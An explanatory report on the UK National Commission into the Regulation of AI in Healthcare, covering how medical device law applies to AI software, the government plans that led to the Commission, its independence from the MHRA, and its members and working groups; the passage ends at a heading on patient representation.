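# The UK National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare: its origins, members, remit and evidence

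## What was the Commission, and how was healthcare AI regulated when it began?

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (the Commission) was a temporary expert body that advised the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the United Kingdom's regulator of medicines and medical devices. The MHRA launched it on 26 September 2025 to review the existing rules on artificial intelligence in healthcare and recommend a new framework. The MHRA's web page, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, describes it as non-statutory, meaning that it was not established by an Act of Parliament and had no legal powers of its own. Professor Alastair Denniston, a hospital ophthalmologist, was chair, and Professor Henrietta Hughes, a general practitioner and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, was deputy chair. The Commission published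 its recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all 44 in October (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*).

When the Commission began, the UK had no separate statute for AI in healthcare. AI products either came under general medical device law, which also covers wheelchairs, pregnancy tests and hip implants, or fell outside device law.

### How software becomes a medical device

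The governing text for Great Britain is the UK Government's *Medical Devices Regulations 2002*, in force since 13 June 2002. A medical device, under these Regulations, is any "instrument, apparatus, appliance, software, material or other article" that its manufacturer intends people to use for a medical purpose. There are four such purposes:

- diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease;
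- diagnosing, monitoring, treating, alleviating or compensating for an injury or handicap;
- investigating, replacing or modifying the anatomy or a physiological process;
- controlling conception.

A further condition excludes products that act on the body mainly as drugs do. Software does not, so whether an AI product qualifies depends only on its purpose.

In law, a product's "intended purpose" is the use that the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions or in promotional material. Two companies could therefore sell identical code and only one of them would be selling a medical device. Neither the type of technology nor the setting determines whether a product is a medical device. The MHRA's July 2026 guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, gives the example of software that reproduces a medical textbook on screen. A doctor may use it while working out a diagnosis,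 but reproducing a text is not a diagnostic purpose, so the software is not a device. A disclaimer such as "This product is not for diagnosis" has no effect if the company's website or sales presentation implies the opposite.

The manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether a product is a medical device, according to the NHS's *Determining if a technology is a medical device*. This applies even if the product is free, because the Regulations treat free supply as placing a device on the market.

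### Risk classes and the checks before sale

Medical devices belong to one of four classes, which are, in order of increasing risk, I, IIa, IIb and III. The criteria come from a 1993 European directive that British law kept after Brexit. Two of its rules matter most for software. Rule 10 puts devices that allow "direct diagnosis" or monitor vital physiological processes in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if they monitor vital signs whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger. Rule 12 puts all other "active" (powered) devices in Class I. Software counts as active, so it is in Class I unless another rule puts it in a higher class.

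Much then depends on the meaning of "direct diagnosis". The MHRA applies the term to a device if it gives the diagnosis by itself, if it supplies decisive information for making the diagnosis, or if its maker claims that it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. If the public uses the device, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough.

The class determines who checks the product. The MHRA's *Call for Evidence* (2025), the questionnaire that the Commission opened that December, summarises the procedure. The manufacturer of a low-risk device checks it against the legal requirements and declares that it conforms. For a medium-risk or high-risk device (Class IIa and above), an independent organisation called an Approved Body must agree, after reviewing the clinical evidence, the risk management, the manufacturing and quality systems, and the labelling and instructions. The manufacturer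 then registers the device with the MHRA and may sell it in Great Britain. The MHRA oversees the system but does not itself examine the product before sale on either route.

*National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, an article from the health technology news service HTN, summarises the Commission's final report. According to this summary, many AI products enter the market as self-declared Class I devices, which leaves a limited understanding of their risks and benefits to patients. The Commission thought some of these products may warrant more oversight before use.

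EU device law applies in Northern Ireland, unlike in the rest of the UK. Under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement between the UK and the European Union, Northern Ireland follows that law in return for access to both the UK's internal market and the EU's single market. A manufacturer selling there therefore needs a European certificate and the CE mark.

### What a manufacturer must do after sale

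New rules on post-market surveillance, the monitoring of a device once it is on sale, took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025, about three months before the Commission's launch. Under the MHRA's guide to the rules, *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2025), the manufacturer must have a written plan for gathering real-world information, analysing it and using the results to make corrections. It should ask users for feedback, including patients where relevant, and must also watch for public safety information about competitors' similar products.

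It then reports on the results at intervals that depend on the class:

| Class | Who checks before sale | Regular report after sale | Minimum update |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The manufacturer itself, for most products | Post-market surveillance report | Every 3 years |
| IIa | Approved Body | Periodic safety update report | Every 2 years |
| IIb | Approved Body | Periodic safety update report | Every year |
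| III | Approved Body | Periodic safety update report | Every year |

Approved Bodies consider the periodic safety update reports when they review whether a certificate should remain valid. The MHRA does not routinely receive either kind of report, but it can request one, and the manufacturer then has three working days to provide it.

Manufacturers must report serious incidents more quickly. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. For diagnostic products, a wrong result that goes on to support a clinical decision is an incident, and the MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* counts misdiagnosis and delayed diagnosis as indirect harm. If an AI tool for reading brain scans misses a stroke, and the patient is treated late and dies, the manufacturer must tell the MHRA within ten days of learning of the incident. The same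 deadline applies if the patient survives with a kind of serious harm that the company's risk analysis had not foreseen. The deadline is fifteen days for other serious incidents and two days for a serious threat to public health. Manufacturers must also report a user's mistake that could have caused serious harm, if poor design or unclear instructions contributed to it.

The MHRA's *Summary of main changes introduced with the statutory instrument (SI)* (2025) lists the plan as newly mandatory and the fifteen-day limit as reduced from thirty days. Manufacturers must also submit a trend report when the frequency or severity of incidents rises significantly above thresholds they set beforehand, if the increase could worsen the balance of risk and benefit. They must correct faults in products already in use and notify the customers affected.

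Nearly all of these duties rest on the manufacturer, and they work only if the manufacturer finds out that something went wrong. It will usually hear about a broken infusion pump. But if software's accuracy falls by a few percentage points in one hospital, perhaps because the hospital bought a new scanner, individual clinicians may see no sign of it. The drop may then go unreported unless the company's plan provides for measuring accuracy at that site. The rules also exempt devices that a healthcare establishment makes in-house, which would include an AI model that a hospital builds for its own use.

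Patients, carers and health professionals can also use the Yellow Card scheme to report suspected side effects of medicines and suspected problems with medical devices, including software, to the MHRA. When the MHRA passes an incident on to a manufacturer, the company must investigate and report back within the usual time limits. If the MHRA decides the incident was serious, the company must treat it as serious even if it disagrees.

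### The other bodies, and a reform already under way

Device law covers the product, and other bodies cover its adoption and use. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether new technologies, including AI, are useful enough for the National Health Service (NHS) to fund. The Care Quality Commission registers and inspects the organisations that provide health and social care in England. Professional regulators, such as the General Medical Council for doctors, set standards for individual practitioners and can restrict or end their right to practise.

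The MHRA had also begun its own reforms. Its Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme, which it dates to 2023, aimed to clarify which software counts as a medical device, match risk classes more closely to actual risk, and settle how manufacturers should handle AI models that change over time. The Commission took up much the same questions two years later.

### One tool, with and without a diagnosis

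An ambient scribe, which is software that listens to a consultation and writes it down, shows how these rules work in practice. The NHS calls the wider category ambient voice technology.

In its simplest form, the scribe produces a transcript of only what was said, which the clinician checks and corrects. The MHRA treats this as administrative work, so the scribe is not a medical device. It has no risk class, no Approved Body assesses it, its maker need not register it, and the surveillance rules do not apply. The same is true if the scribe summarises the conversation, drafts a letter for the clinician to edit, or suggests clinical codes for conditions named in the conversation.

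If the company adds a "generated insights" button that suggests diagnoses and treatment options based on the conversation, the scribe becomes a medical device. In the MHRA's version of this example, this is true even though the company still describes the product as administrative and warns that the insights do not replace ordinary methods of diagnosis. If the software estimates how likely the patient is to have a disease, and its maker intends clinicians to rely on that estimate when choosing treatment, the MHRA regards the estimate as decisive information. That counts as direct diagnosis under Rule 10, so the product is Class IIa.

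Because of one added feature, the company now needs a certificate from an Approved Body, which will ask for clinical evidence. It also has to register the device, write a surveillance plan, report serious incidents within days and update its safety report at least every two years.

Software can also become a medical device because of how it is advertised, without any change to its code. The MHRA gives the example of a scribe that only summarises, but whose maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". The scribe is a device because that claim gives it a medical purpose.

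The MHRA published these examples in July 2026, ten months after the Commission started. Practice had been stricter in one respect before then, because a scribe's maker had needed a Class I registration to join the NHS's list of self-certified suppliers, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. The college calls the new guidance a departure. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* lists a self-declared Class I status for TORTUS, a scribe that went through the AI Airlock (the MHRA's programme for testing real AI devices under supervision).

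Because plain scribes fall outside device law, it is largely up to their users to catch errors. The letter sent to NHS bodies with the guidance, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), makes users responsible for checking anything the software writes before they rely on it. Hospital boards should have a process for spotting new functions that might turn a product into a device, and contracts that let them monitor performance, including when the underlying AI model changes. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* records objections from doctors and patient advocates that this puts patients at risk and leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The objection has force, because device law does not require the maker of a scribe outside the definition to report serious incidents. Self-declared Class I registration would bring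 that duty, though it is a weak safeguard because nobody outside the company checks the product.

### Software that changes, and tools outside the definition

Two difficulties with these rules lay behind the review. First, an Approved Body assesses a product as it stands at a particular time, but AI software may need to change often to stay accurate. Its developer may want to retrain it when patients or equipment change, or a supplier may replace the language model underneath it. The Commission eventually concluded that the current framework "does not enable this best practice easily", as quoted by HTN. The 2025 surveillance rules help to detect problems after a change, but they do not let manufacturers get a planned series of changes authorised in advance. Second, generative AI can behave differently in different circumstances even when nobody has altered it, as Professor Neil Lawrence,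 who chaired the Commission's technology working group, said in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

The other difficulty concerns products that are not medical devices. When the MHRA asked for evidence, it cited a survey estimate that just under one in ten people use AI chatbots as their main source of health information. If the company behind a general-purpose chatbot makes no medical claim for it, the chatbot may have no medical purpose in law, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

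Ambient scribes raise a similar problem. Many now use generative AI, which sometimes invents things, so a summary could include a condition that neither the doctor nor the patient mentioned. The MHRA holds that such unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new intended purpose, so the scribe stays outside device law, even though the invented condition could end up in the patient's record if the clinician misses it. The agency expects manufacturers to design against such errors, but its guidance is generally not legally binding and does not cover the handling of non-device products. The MHRA had already accepted in the *Call for Evidence* that a future framework should also consider such tools.

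## Who set up the Commission, and why?

The MHRA set up the Commission, but ministers decided to rewrite the rules on healthcare AI. In July 2025 the UK government published two plans, one for the health service in England and one for the life sciences industry. In both, it promised a review of the regulations that year and a new framework in 2026, with the MHRA leading. The Commission began about ten weeks after the second plan, to advise the MHRA on that framework.

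### What the two plans promised

The UK government's *Fit for the future* (2025), the executive summary of the 10 Year Health Plan for England, states the goal to "make the NHS the most AI-enabled care system in the world", which later documents about the Commission repeat. All hospitals are to be "fully AI-enabled" within the plan's ten years. The same passage presents the plan as a way to make the NHS a source of economic growth.

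The full plan mentions device regulation in its chapter on innovation. There the UK government drew on its consultations with the sector to list reasons why the UK had fallen behind since 2010 in adopting new technology. One was that the country does not reliably apply streamlined and proportionate regulation, "often demanding perfection from new products, even when the status quo is poor".

This is partly an argument about safety. Suppose radiologists miss some early cancers, and a new AI tool would help them miss fewer but still makes mistakes. A regulator that holds the tool back until it is nearly faultless protects patients from the tool's mistakes but leaves them exposed to the cancers that radiologists already miss. The argument holds only if the tool is better than current practice in the hospitals that will use it, and somebody has to collect evidence of that. A large part of the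 Commission's task was to consider how much of this evidence a company should produce before sale and how much afterwards.

The government made its commitment on regulation under the second of the plan's five "big bets", the technologies it wanted the NHS to concentrate on. Ministers planned to review the regulations in 2025 and publish a new framework for medical devices, including AI, in 2026. They wanted "faster, risk proportionate and more predictable routes to market", and they expected the MHRA to make the UK "the fastest and safest place to regulate AI and software in the world". The NHS would start to roll out validated AI diagnostic tools, and administrative tools such as AI scribes, from 2027, the year after the new framework was due.

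The UK government's *Life Sciences Sector Plan* followed on 16 July 2025. Its Action 25 is to "reduce unwarranted barriers to market entry", and one of the action's seven parts repeats the promise on AI, this time that the MHRA will be the "fastest, safest, and quickest place" to regulate AI and software. A timetable near the end of the plan sets a firmer deadline for the new framework, which the MHRA is to publish by summer 2026. Action 25 also gives the MHRA more money to meet, and if possible beat, its statutory deadlines and to expand the AI Airlock.

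The Sector Plan cites a 2024 industry survey in which 33% of medical technology firms said they had withdrawn products from the UK market because of regulatory and procurement barriers. The figure combines two causes and covers every kind of device, so it cannot show how far regulation was holding back AI.

These passages assign the work to the MHRA and do not mention a commission. The MHRA (2025) said in its July newsletter that the health plan called on it to speed up the regulatory pathways for AI-enabled devices. When the Sector Plan came out, the agency's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said in a statement that he fully supported the plan's ambition (MHRA, 2025). The agency already had its own reform programme for software and AI, so it could have written the framework internally, but it chose to bring in outside experts first.

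The health plan applies only to England, because health policy is devolved, but the device rules that the MHRA would be rewriting also apply in Scotland and Wales. A goal for the English NHS therefore helped to start a review that affects patients in other health services.

### The launch

The UK government announced the Commission on 26 September 2025 in *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*. The headline and most of the opening were about speed. The government said the NHS "should get quicker access to the latest AI tools", and that experts from companies "like Google and Microsoft" would join clinicians, researchers and patient advocates in advising on a new "regulatory rulebook".

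Two ministers explained the Commission's purpose. Liz Kendall, the Science and Technology Secretary, wanted patients to benefit "quickly and safely" from AI that helps doctors find and treat disease earlier. Zubir Ahmed, the Health Innovation Minister, said that AI could transform healthcare "but only if we get the regulation right", and promised to keep the highest safety standards. Tallon wanted regulation "to move at the pace of innovation" and said that maintaining patient safety and public confidence was crucial. He also said, before the Commission had met, that the MHRA "will act on the recommendations of the Commission", a commitment the ministers did not make.

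The announcement names two problems. The more prominent is regulatory uncertainty, which the government blamed for holding back AI note-taking assistants. The government also wanted clearer rules for AI in radiology and pathology, and for systems that monitor patients at home and alert staff when a patient deteriorates. The other problem is technical and gets less space. An AI product may work less well over time or for some groups of patients, and this has more possible causes than it would with a pill or a piece of hardware. *Usher Director appointed to new National AI Commission on Healthcare Regulation*, a notice from the University of Edinburgh's Usher Institute, whose director had joined the Commission, lists more specific dangers: hallucinations (invented output), bias, and model drift (a change in a model's performance as the conditions around it change).

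Uncertainty and risk need different remedies. A regulator can end uncertainty by placing a product clearly inside or outside the rules. Companies benefit from knowing either way, but patients may not be equally safe in both cases. The MHRA later left plain AI scribes outside device law, which gave their makers clarity but did not require them to report serious incidents.

The government reported that every stroke unit in England was already using AI to help interpret brain scans and that half of hospital trusts were deploying it to help diagnose conditions such as lung cancer. The announcement gives only one figure for results, a 42% reduction in diagnostic errors at hospitals with AI-supported diagnostics. It attributes this figure to "separate research" without naming the study, the hospitals or the diseases, so the figure is not a sound basis for judging how much patients lose when regulation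 delays a product.

### Speed and safety in the founding documents

The balance between the two aims shifted when the commissioners took over the work from ministers. At their first meeting, on 15 October 2025, the commissioners discussed a framework that would support innovation and global competitiveness "while recognising that patient safety is paramount", according to the MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2025). When the final recommendations came out in September 2026, the MHRA's page for them listed three parts of the Commission's mission: to help patients benefit from safe and effective AI, to support the government's ambition for the most AI-enabled health system in the world, and to create a competitive regulatory environment that attracts investment.

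| Document | On speed, adoption and growth | On safety |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, 10 Year Health Plan (July 2025) | Regulation as a barrier to adoption; faster routes to market; rollout from 2027 | "Safest" paired with "fastest"; rules in proportion to risk; continuous monitoring of algorithms by 2035 |
| UK government, Sector Plan (July 2025) | Fewer barriers to market entry; regulatory deadlines to meet or beat | "Safest" between "fastest" and "quickest"; quicker access "where safe and cost-effective" |
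| UK government, launch announcement (September 2025) | Headline and opening; investment in the UK | A condition on faster access; prominent in the quotations from ministers and Tallon |
| MHRA, first minutes (October 2025) | Support for innovation and competitiveness | "Paramount" |
| MHRA, page for the final report (September 2026) | Two of the three parts of the mission | In the first part of the mission, as a quality of the AI that patients should get |

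All five documents include both speed and safety as aims, and none proposes to sacrifice safety. But the two plans set dates and deadlines for speed that an outsider can check, while they mention safety only as an adjective or a condition. None of the seven parts of Action 25 sets a safety target, such as a limit on how long a faulty product may stay in use before somebody notices. An official judged on Action 25 would find it much easier to prove that approvals had become faster than that they had stayed safe.

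The slogan also changed, from ministers' "fastest and safest" at the start to the Commission's "safe, fast and trusted" by the end. Denniston uses the same phrase in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare* to describe the framework he wants. The word order is only slight evidence of priorities, but adding "trusted" makes public confidence an aim of its own. A framework could therefore be quick and reasonably safe and still fail because the public did not trust it.

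Many of those involved deny that the aims conflict. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, where the commissioner Neil Lawrence is a professor, calls the choice between regulating AI and innovating with it a "false dichotomy", because much innovation cannot happen without trustworthy institutions to evaluate it. This argument is persuasive for a hospital that will not buy an AI tool until somebody credible has checked it, but less so for a small company that has a good product and cannot afford another year of clinical studies. For that company, an extra requirement before sale is simply a delay, and the regulator has to decide whether the added safety justifies it.

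### Legal and practical standing

The Health Research Authority (HRA, 2025) wrote that "the government has launched" the Commission, while according to the MHRA's own page, the MHRA established it. Both accounts are accurate enough, because the MHRA is an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care and so belongs to the government whose ministers announced the Commission.

Because the Commission was non-statutory, the government could have closed it without passing a law. The Commission could not compel a company to hand over accuracy data or a hospital to disclose an incident, so it relied on what people chose to tell it. Its recommendations were not legally binding, but they had practical force because Tallon promised to act on them and the government later accepted them.

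The Commission also had few resources of its own. The June 2026 report on its research and engagement, published by the UK government, says that the work was done within existing government funding and that commissioners and working group members were unpaid. The MHRA provided the secretariat, governance and operational support, and the Commission used the agency's general contact address. As "sponsoring organisation", the MHRA oversaw the research programme, which included commissioning the research, but the report's executive summary says the Commission commissioned it. The commissioners probably helped decide what to research while the MHRA arranged the contracts, since an unpaid advisory group is poorly placed to sign them.

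The Sector Plan set a deadline of summer 2026 for a framework. The Commission could only advise, so its report that September did not meet the deadline, but recommended what a framework should contain. According to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026), the MHRA then promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, and a consultation in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and which risk class they belong in.

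### How independent was it?

The launch announcement called the Commission an "expert, non-statutory advisory body" and did not describe it as independent. In it, one of the new commissioners, Professor Cathie Sudlow, spoke of "this MHRA-led Commission". The MHRA's minutes of the first meeting, held less than three weeks later, record that the government had announced an "independent" group "hosted by" the agency. By September 2026 the MHRA was using "independent" in the headline of its press release, and Tallon was welcoming an "authoritative and independent report". Usage outside the agency varied. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England's health services, called the Commission "an independent expert advisory body established by the MHRA" in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors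 AI in NHS hospitals, called it "the MHRA's expert commission" in a supportive comment that the MHRA published.

The documents give several reasons to doubt the Commission's independence from the MHRA. The MHRA founded the Commission, staffed it and oversaw its research, and the Commission then advised giving the MHRA stronger powers, including enforcement powers. The agency had an obvious interest in that advice. The minutes of the first meeting also list Paul Goldsmith, a non-executive director of the MHRA and chair of its regulatory and safety committee, as an attendee, although he was not one of the twelve commissioners named at the launch. Denniston set out his principles for regulation in the MHRA's strategy blog series, with a foreword by the agency.

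The MHRA also produced the June 2026 evidence report, and how a report summarises evidence can influence its readers. According to the report, the central problem is how to design rules that keep patients safe and earn their trust without holding up useful products, rather than whether AI needs tighter regulation. Whether to regulate AI more tightly is a reasonable question, and the MHRA had already accepted a government instruction to speed up approvals when it set that question aside. However, Denniston and Hughes signed the foreword, so the framing may have been theirs as much as the MHRA's.

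The Commission's mission was a more basic limit. Because it was set up partly to support the ambition of making the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world, it could advise on how to get there safely but was badly placed to conclude that the ambition was mistaken or that the NHS should wait. This limit came from the Commission's dependence on ministers more than on the MHRA, so a different secretariat would not have removed it.

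Much of this, however, is how governments ordinarily take expert advice. Outside specialists have no staff, so the body that wants the advice provides some, and a regulator that will have to apply the new rules knows things about the old ones that the specialists need to hear. The commissioners had careers elsewhere and took no fee, so the MHRA had little financial influence over them. Other organisations also gathered some of the evidence. The charity coalition National Voices ran focus groups, the trade association techUK and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, helped to run roundtables, and the Health Foundation published its research with the public under its own name. The MHRA could not give itself new enforcement powers on the Commission's advice, because that would require ministers and, for a change in the law, Parliament.

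The Commission's advice gives some further evidence that it was independent of ministers. The two plans were mainly meant to stop regulation from holding up good products. The Commission agreed about faster access, but it also recommended continuous monitoring of devices in use, tougher enforcement, and a public way to look up safety information, including adverse incidents. Commissioners who were only carrying out the ministers' wishes would have had little reason to add so much. However, these additions do not show that the Commission was independent of the MHRA, because a regulator might well want most of them.

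The government's response is ambiguous in the same way. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) was published on 6 October, 26 days after the recommendations, and accepted all of them. In comments to Healthcare Today, Denniston took this as a sign that the government had listened to the Commission and to the more than 12,000 people who had contributed. But the same response would be expected if officials had followed the work for a year and the commissioners already knew what the government could accept. "Independent" fairly describes where most of the commissioners worked and their freedom to disagree with the MHRA, but it fits the Commission's resources, research programme and mission much less well.

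## Who sat on the Commission and its working groups?

The Commission had two tiers. The commissioners formed the Core Commission, which met monthly, and four working groups advised them. Most of the commissioners were doctors, academics or heads of health organisations. The big technology companies sat on one of the working groups, although much of the launch coverage implied they would be on the Commission itself.

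### The commissioners

The MHRA names twelve commissioners on its membership page:

| Commissioner | Main post | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Professor Alastair Denniston (Chair) | Professor of Regulatory Science and Innovation, University of Birmingham; NHS consultant | Regulatory science, ophthalmology |
| Professor Henrietta Hughes (Deputy Chair) | Patient Safety Commissioner for England | Patient safety, general practice |
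| Dame Jennifer Dixon | Chief Executive, the Health Foundation | Health policy |
| Dr Vish Ratnasuriya | GP; Chair, Our Health Partnership | Primary care |
| Richard Stubbs | Chief Executive, Health Innovation Yorkshire & Humber | NHS innovation |
| Dr Barry Stein | Chief Clinical Innovation Officer, Hartford HealthCare, United States | Use of AI in hospitals, radiology |
| Professor Cathie Sudlow | Director, Usher Institute, University of Edinburgh | Population health research |
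| Dr Gabriella Spinelli | Director, RADIANT-CERSI, Brunel University of London | Regulatory science |
| Professor Neil Lawrence | DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, University of Cambridge | Machine learning |
| Professor Richard Susskind | President, Society for Computers and Law | Law and the future of the professions |
| Dr Ricardo Baptista Leite | Chief Executive, HealthAI | International work on responsible health AI |
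| Dr Brian Anderson | Chief Executive, Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) | Standards for health AI, mainly in the United States |

Denniston and Spinelli both run centres for regulatory science, the study of how to test new products and design the rules for them. Both centres cover AI and digital health, so two of the twelve were already working on the Commission's question before it existed. Sudlow is an expert in large collections of health data, which she said at the launch would "play a key role" in regulating AI. For example, checking whether a tool that predicts strokes works as well for women as for men requires linking its predictions to what later happened to the patients.

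Denniston and Hughes still practise as NHS doctors, which the MHRA mentioned in the headline of its press release about the final report. Ratnasuriya is a GP, and Stein is a radiologist who also leads the introduction of AI across a large American hospital group. None of the twelve is a nurse, pharmacist or radiographer, although people in all three professions will use AI tools at work. Some in these professions contributed in other ways. The president of the Royal College of Pharmacy, for instance, referred to the college's contribution when the MHRA published the recommendations.

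Ratnasuriya wrote about the first meeting in *Between Innovation and Integrity* (2025), a blog post for Our Health Partnership, the group of general practices that he chairs. He asked whether the developer, the organisation that deploys it or the doctor is responsible for a system that learns or adapts. The answer matters to GPs because a patient or the General Medical Council could hold them to account for an AI tool's mistake. He also wanted regulation to be a "learning system" that changes as evidence comes in, and he left the meeting thinking that the other commissioners were considering this too.

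Susskind was the only commissioner whose main field was law, and he is known for work on how AI will change the professions rather than on injury claims. According to the MHRA's minutes, the commissioners agreed at their second meeting that unclear liability was a "significant blocker" to the use of AI in healthcare. They discussed work on the subject by outside legal and health bodies, and possible research or collaboration. One legal specialist among twelve commissioners was probably too few for a problem they considered so significant.

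Baptista Leite leads HealthAI, which promotes the responsible use of AI in healthcare internationally, and Anderson leads CHAI, which does the same mostly in the United States. In the UK government's launch announcement, Anderson said he would bring "the voice of the private sector", by which he meant health systems, startups and technology partners.

Most of the twelve earn their living by developing, studying or spreading health AI or other new health technology. This is hard to avoid, because people who know a technology well usually thought it worth working on. But none of them had a post that would lead them to argue that the NHS should use less of it. Hughes came closest, because her job is to look for harm to patients, and she said at the launch that AI "must be carefully regulated".

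### Two more people at the table

In practice the Core Commission had more than twelve people. The MHRA's minutes of the second meeting, on 20 November 2025, mark Raymond Chua as new. Chua is chief executive of Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, which regulates medicines and medical devices, and he was the only head of a national regulator in the group. The commissioners discussed the experience of Singapore, the EU and the United States at that meeting.

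The other addition is Paul Goldsmith, the non-executive director of the MHRA who had attended the first meeting. He also attended the second and third, and the minutes list him among the commissioners without noting any difference in status. By the third meeting, in December, the MHRA's attendance list had fourteen names: the original twelve, Chua and Goldsmith.

At the launch, the government said the MHRA would add any further members to the list on its website. In April 2026 the membership page still listed only the original twelve. Leaving out Chua did little harm, and the MHRA's press release in September mentioned contributors from Singapore. Leaving out Goldsmith is more awkward, because anyone who read only that page would not learn that a director of the regulator was taking part in discussions about its future powers.

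### Were Google and Microsoft on the Commission?

The government announced that the Commission would "bring in experts from big tech companies – like Google and Microsoft". Trade publications repeated this. Medical Device Network's *MHRA establishes commission to advance AI deployment across the NHS* says the Commission includes such experts, and HTN's *National commission launched to tackle regulatory challenges* (2025) refers to "representation from tech suppliers such as Google and Microsoft". PYMNTS (2025), a business news site, more accurately described a commission of doctors, academics and regulatory experts who would consult technology firms.

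The list of members in the government's announcement includes nobody from Google or Microsoft. Lawrence is a professor at Cambridge, though his title could mislead because it includes the name of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI all had places on the Technology Working Group, which Lawrence chaired. The announcement was true if "the Commission" includes its working groups, but most readers would have thought these companies would help to decide the recommendations.

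The private sector had some presence on the Core Commission through Anderson and Lawrence, who is also chief scientist of the company Trent AI.

### The four working groups

The MHRA published a list of the organisations on each working group, in a version dated March 2026:

| Working group | Chair | Entries | Main kinds of member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Whitehall | Lawrence Tallon, chief executive of the MHRA | 13 | Government departments, regulators, national health bodies |
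| Devolved Authorities | Cathie Sudlow | 10 | Governments, health service bodies and universities, mostly in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland |
| Health Systems | Henrietta Hughes | 31 | Hospitals, professional bodies, universities, charities, certification companies |
| Technology | Neil Lawrence | 31 | Technology companies, device makers, investors, trade associations |

These 85 entries cover 82 organisations, because the Welsh Government has two entries in one group, and NHS England and the University of Glasgow each sat on two groups. This count treats Google and Google DeepMind as separate, as the MHRA does.

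Dividing the work among groups kept each discussion manageable, but a company and the doctors who use its product would usually have been in different meetings. For example, Skin Analytics, which makes an AI tool that checks photographs of moles for cancer, was on the Technology group, while the British Association of Dermatologists, whose members see the patients the tool refers, was on Health Systems. The Cross-Whitehall group included NICE, which would assess the tool's value to the NHS, and the NHS Race and Health Observatory, which would want to know whether it works on darker skin. However, the MHRA planned an event in early 2026 to bring the commissioners and all the groups together in person.

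The groups worked on the same subjects as the commissioners. All four had met to discuss post-market oversight before the commissioners took it up in December 2025, and Denniston thanked them for their recommendations. Three of the four chairs were commissioners and could present their group's views directly. The fourth, Tallon, was not a commissioner but gave the commissioners updates as the MHRA's chief executive. The minutes of the first three meetings do not record which group proposed what, so an outsider cannot trace an idea to the commissioners from its source, such as a technology company.

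The **Cross-Whitehall** group had representatives from the two departments most involved, those responsible for health and for science and technology, and from a unit of 10 Downing Street and the Cabinet Office. It also included the Care Quality Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for the government. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, was also a member.

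Many of these bodies would have to act if the Commission recommended something outside the MHRA's powers. For example, only the Care Quality Commission could make AI part of its inspections of hospitals in England. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research, was also in the group, and says in *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) that it was closely involved throughout. It asked for more clarity about when work with AI counts as research. If a hospital compares an AI tool's results with its doctors', staff need to know before they start whether this is a routine quality check or research that needs formal approval.

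The departments in this group were advising the Commission on recommendations that they would later have to judge as part of the government's response.

The **Health Systems** group's task was to examine the "integration, resilience, and performance of health and regulatory systems", according to the British Orthopaedic Association. The group's members included the General Medical Council and the Nursing and Midwifery Council, which regulate doctors and nurses, the Royal College of GPs, the Royal College of Radiologists, the Alan Turing Institute and the Tony Blair Institute.

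All four individual hospital trusts on the list are in London: Chelsea and Westminster, Guy's and St Thomas', King's College Hospital and Moorfields. One of the commissioners' main topics in December was whether healthcare providers can monitor AI once they have installed it. A large London teaching hospital is more likely to have a data team for this than a small rural hospital. The NHS Confederation, which represents health service organisations more widely, could speak for the others, but hearing from one of them directly would have been useful. When the recommendations came out, Dixon said that the "real test" would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to put AI into use and monitor it.

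The group also included BSI, TÜV SÜD and Scarlet, which certify medical devices. They see the evidence that manufacturers submit, so they have practical knowledge that the commissioners needed. But manufacturers pay for certification, so these companies would gain business if more AI products needed a certificate. The MHRA put them in the same group as hospitals and professional bodies, and a reader of the list could easily miss their commercial interest in where the boundaries between risk classes are drawn.

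**Technology.** The large technology companies were Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft AI and Palantir. Other members included makers of medical equipment such as Philips and Medtronic, the consultancies Accenture and Deloitte, the investor General Catalyst and the law firm Bristows. Several smaller companies sell AI for clinical use, including Brainomix, whose software helps doctors read stroke scans, and Heidi AI, which makes an ambient scribe. ABHI, the trade association for British health technology companies, was also a member. Its chief executive had said at the launch that he wanted industry to play "an active role in shaping supportive regulation".

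This group included no hospital, university or patient organisation, apart from Lawrence's university post. OpenAI was not a member either, a notable gap because many people ask ChatGPT about their health and the commissioners discussed AI products that the public uses directly. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were members and all make general-purpose chatbots, so they could still explain how these work.

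### Who spoke for patients?

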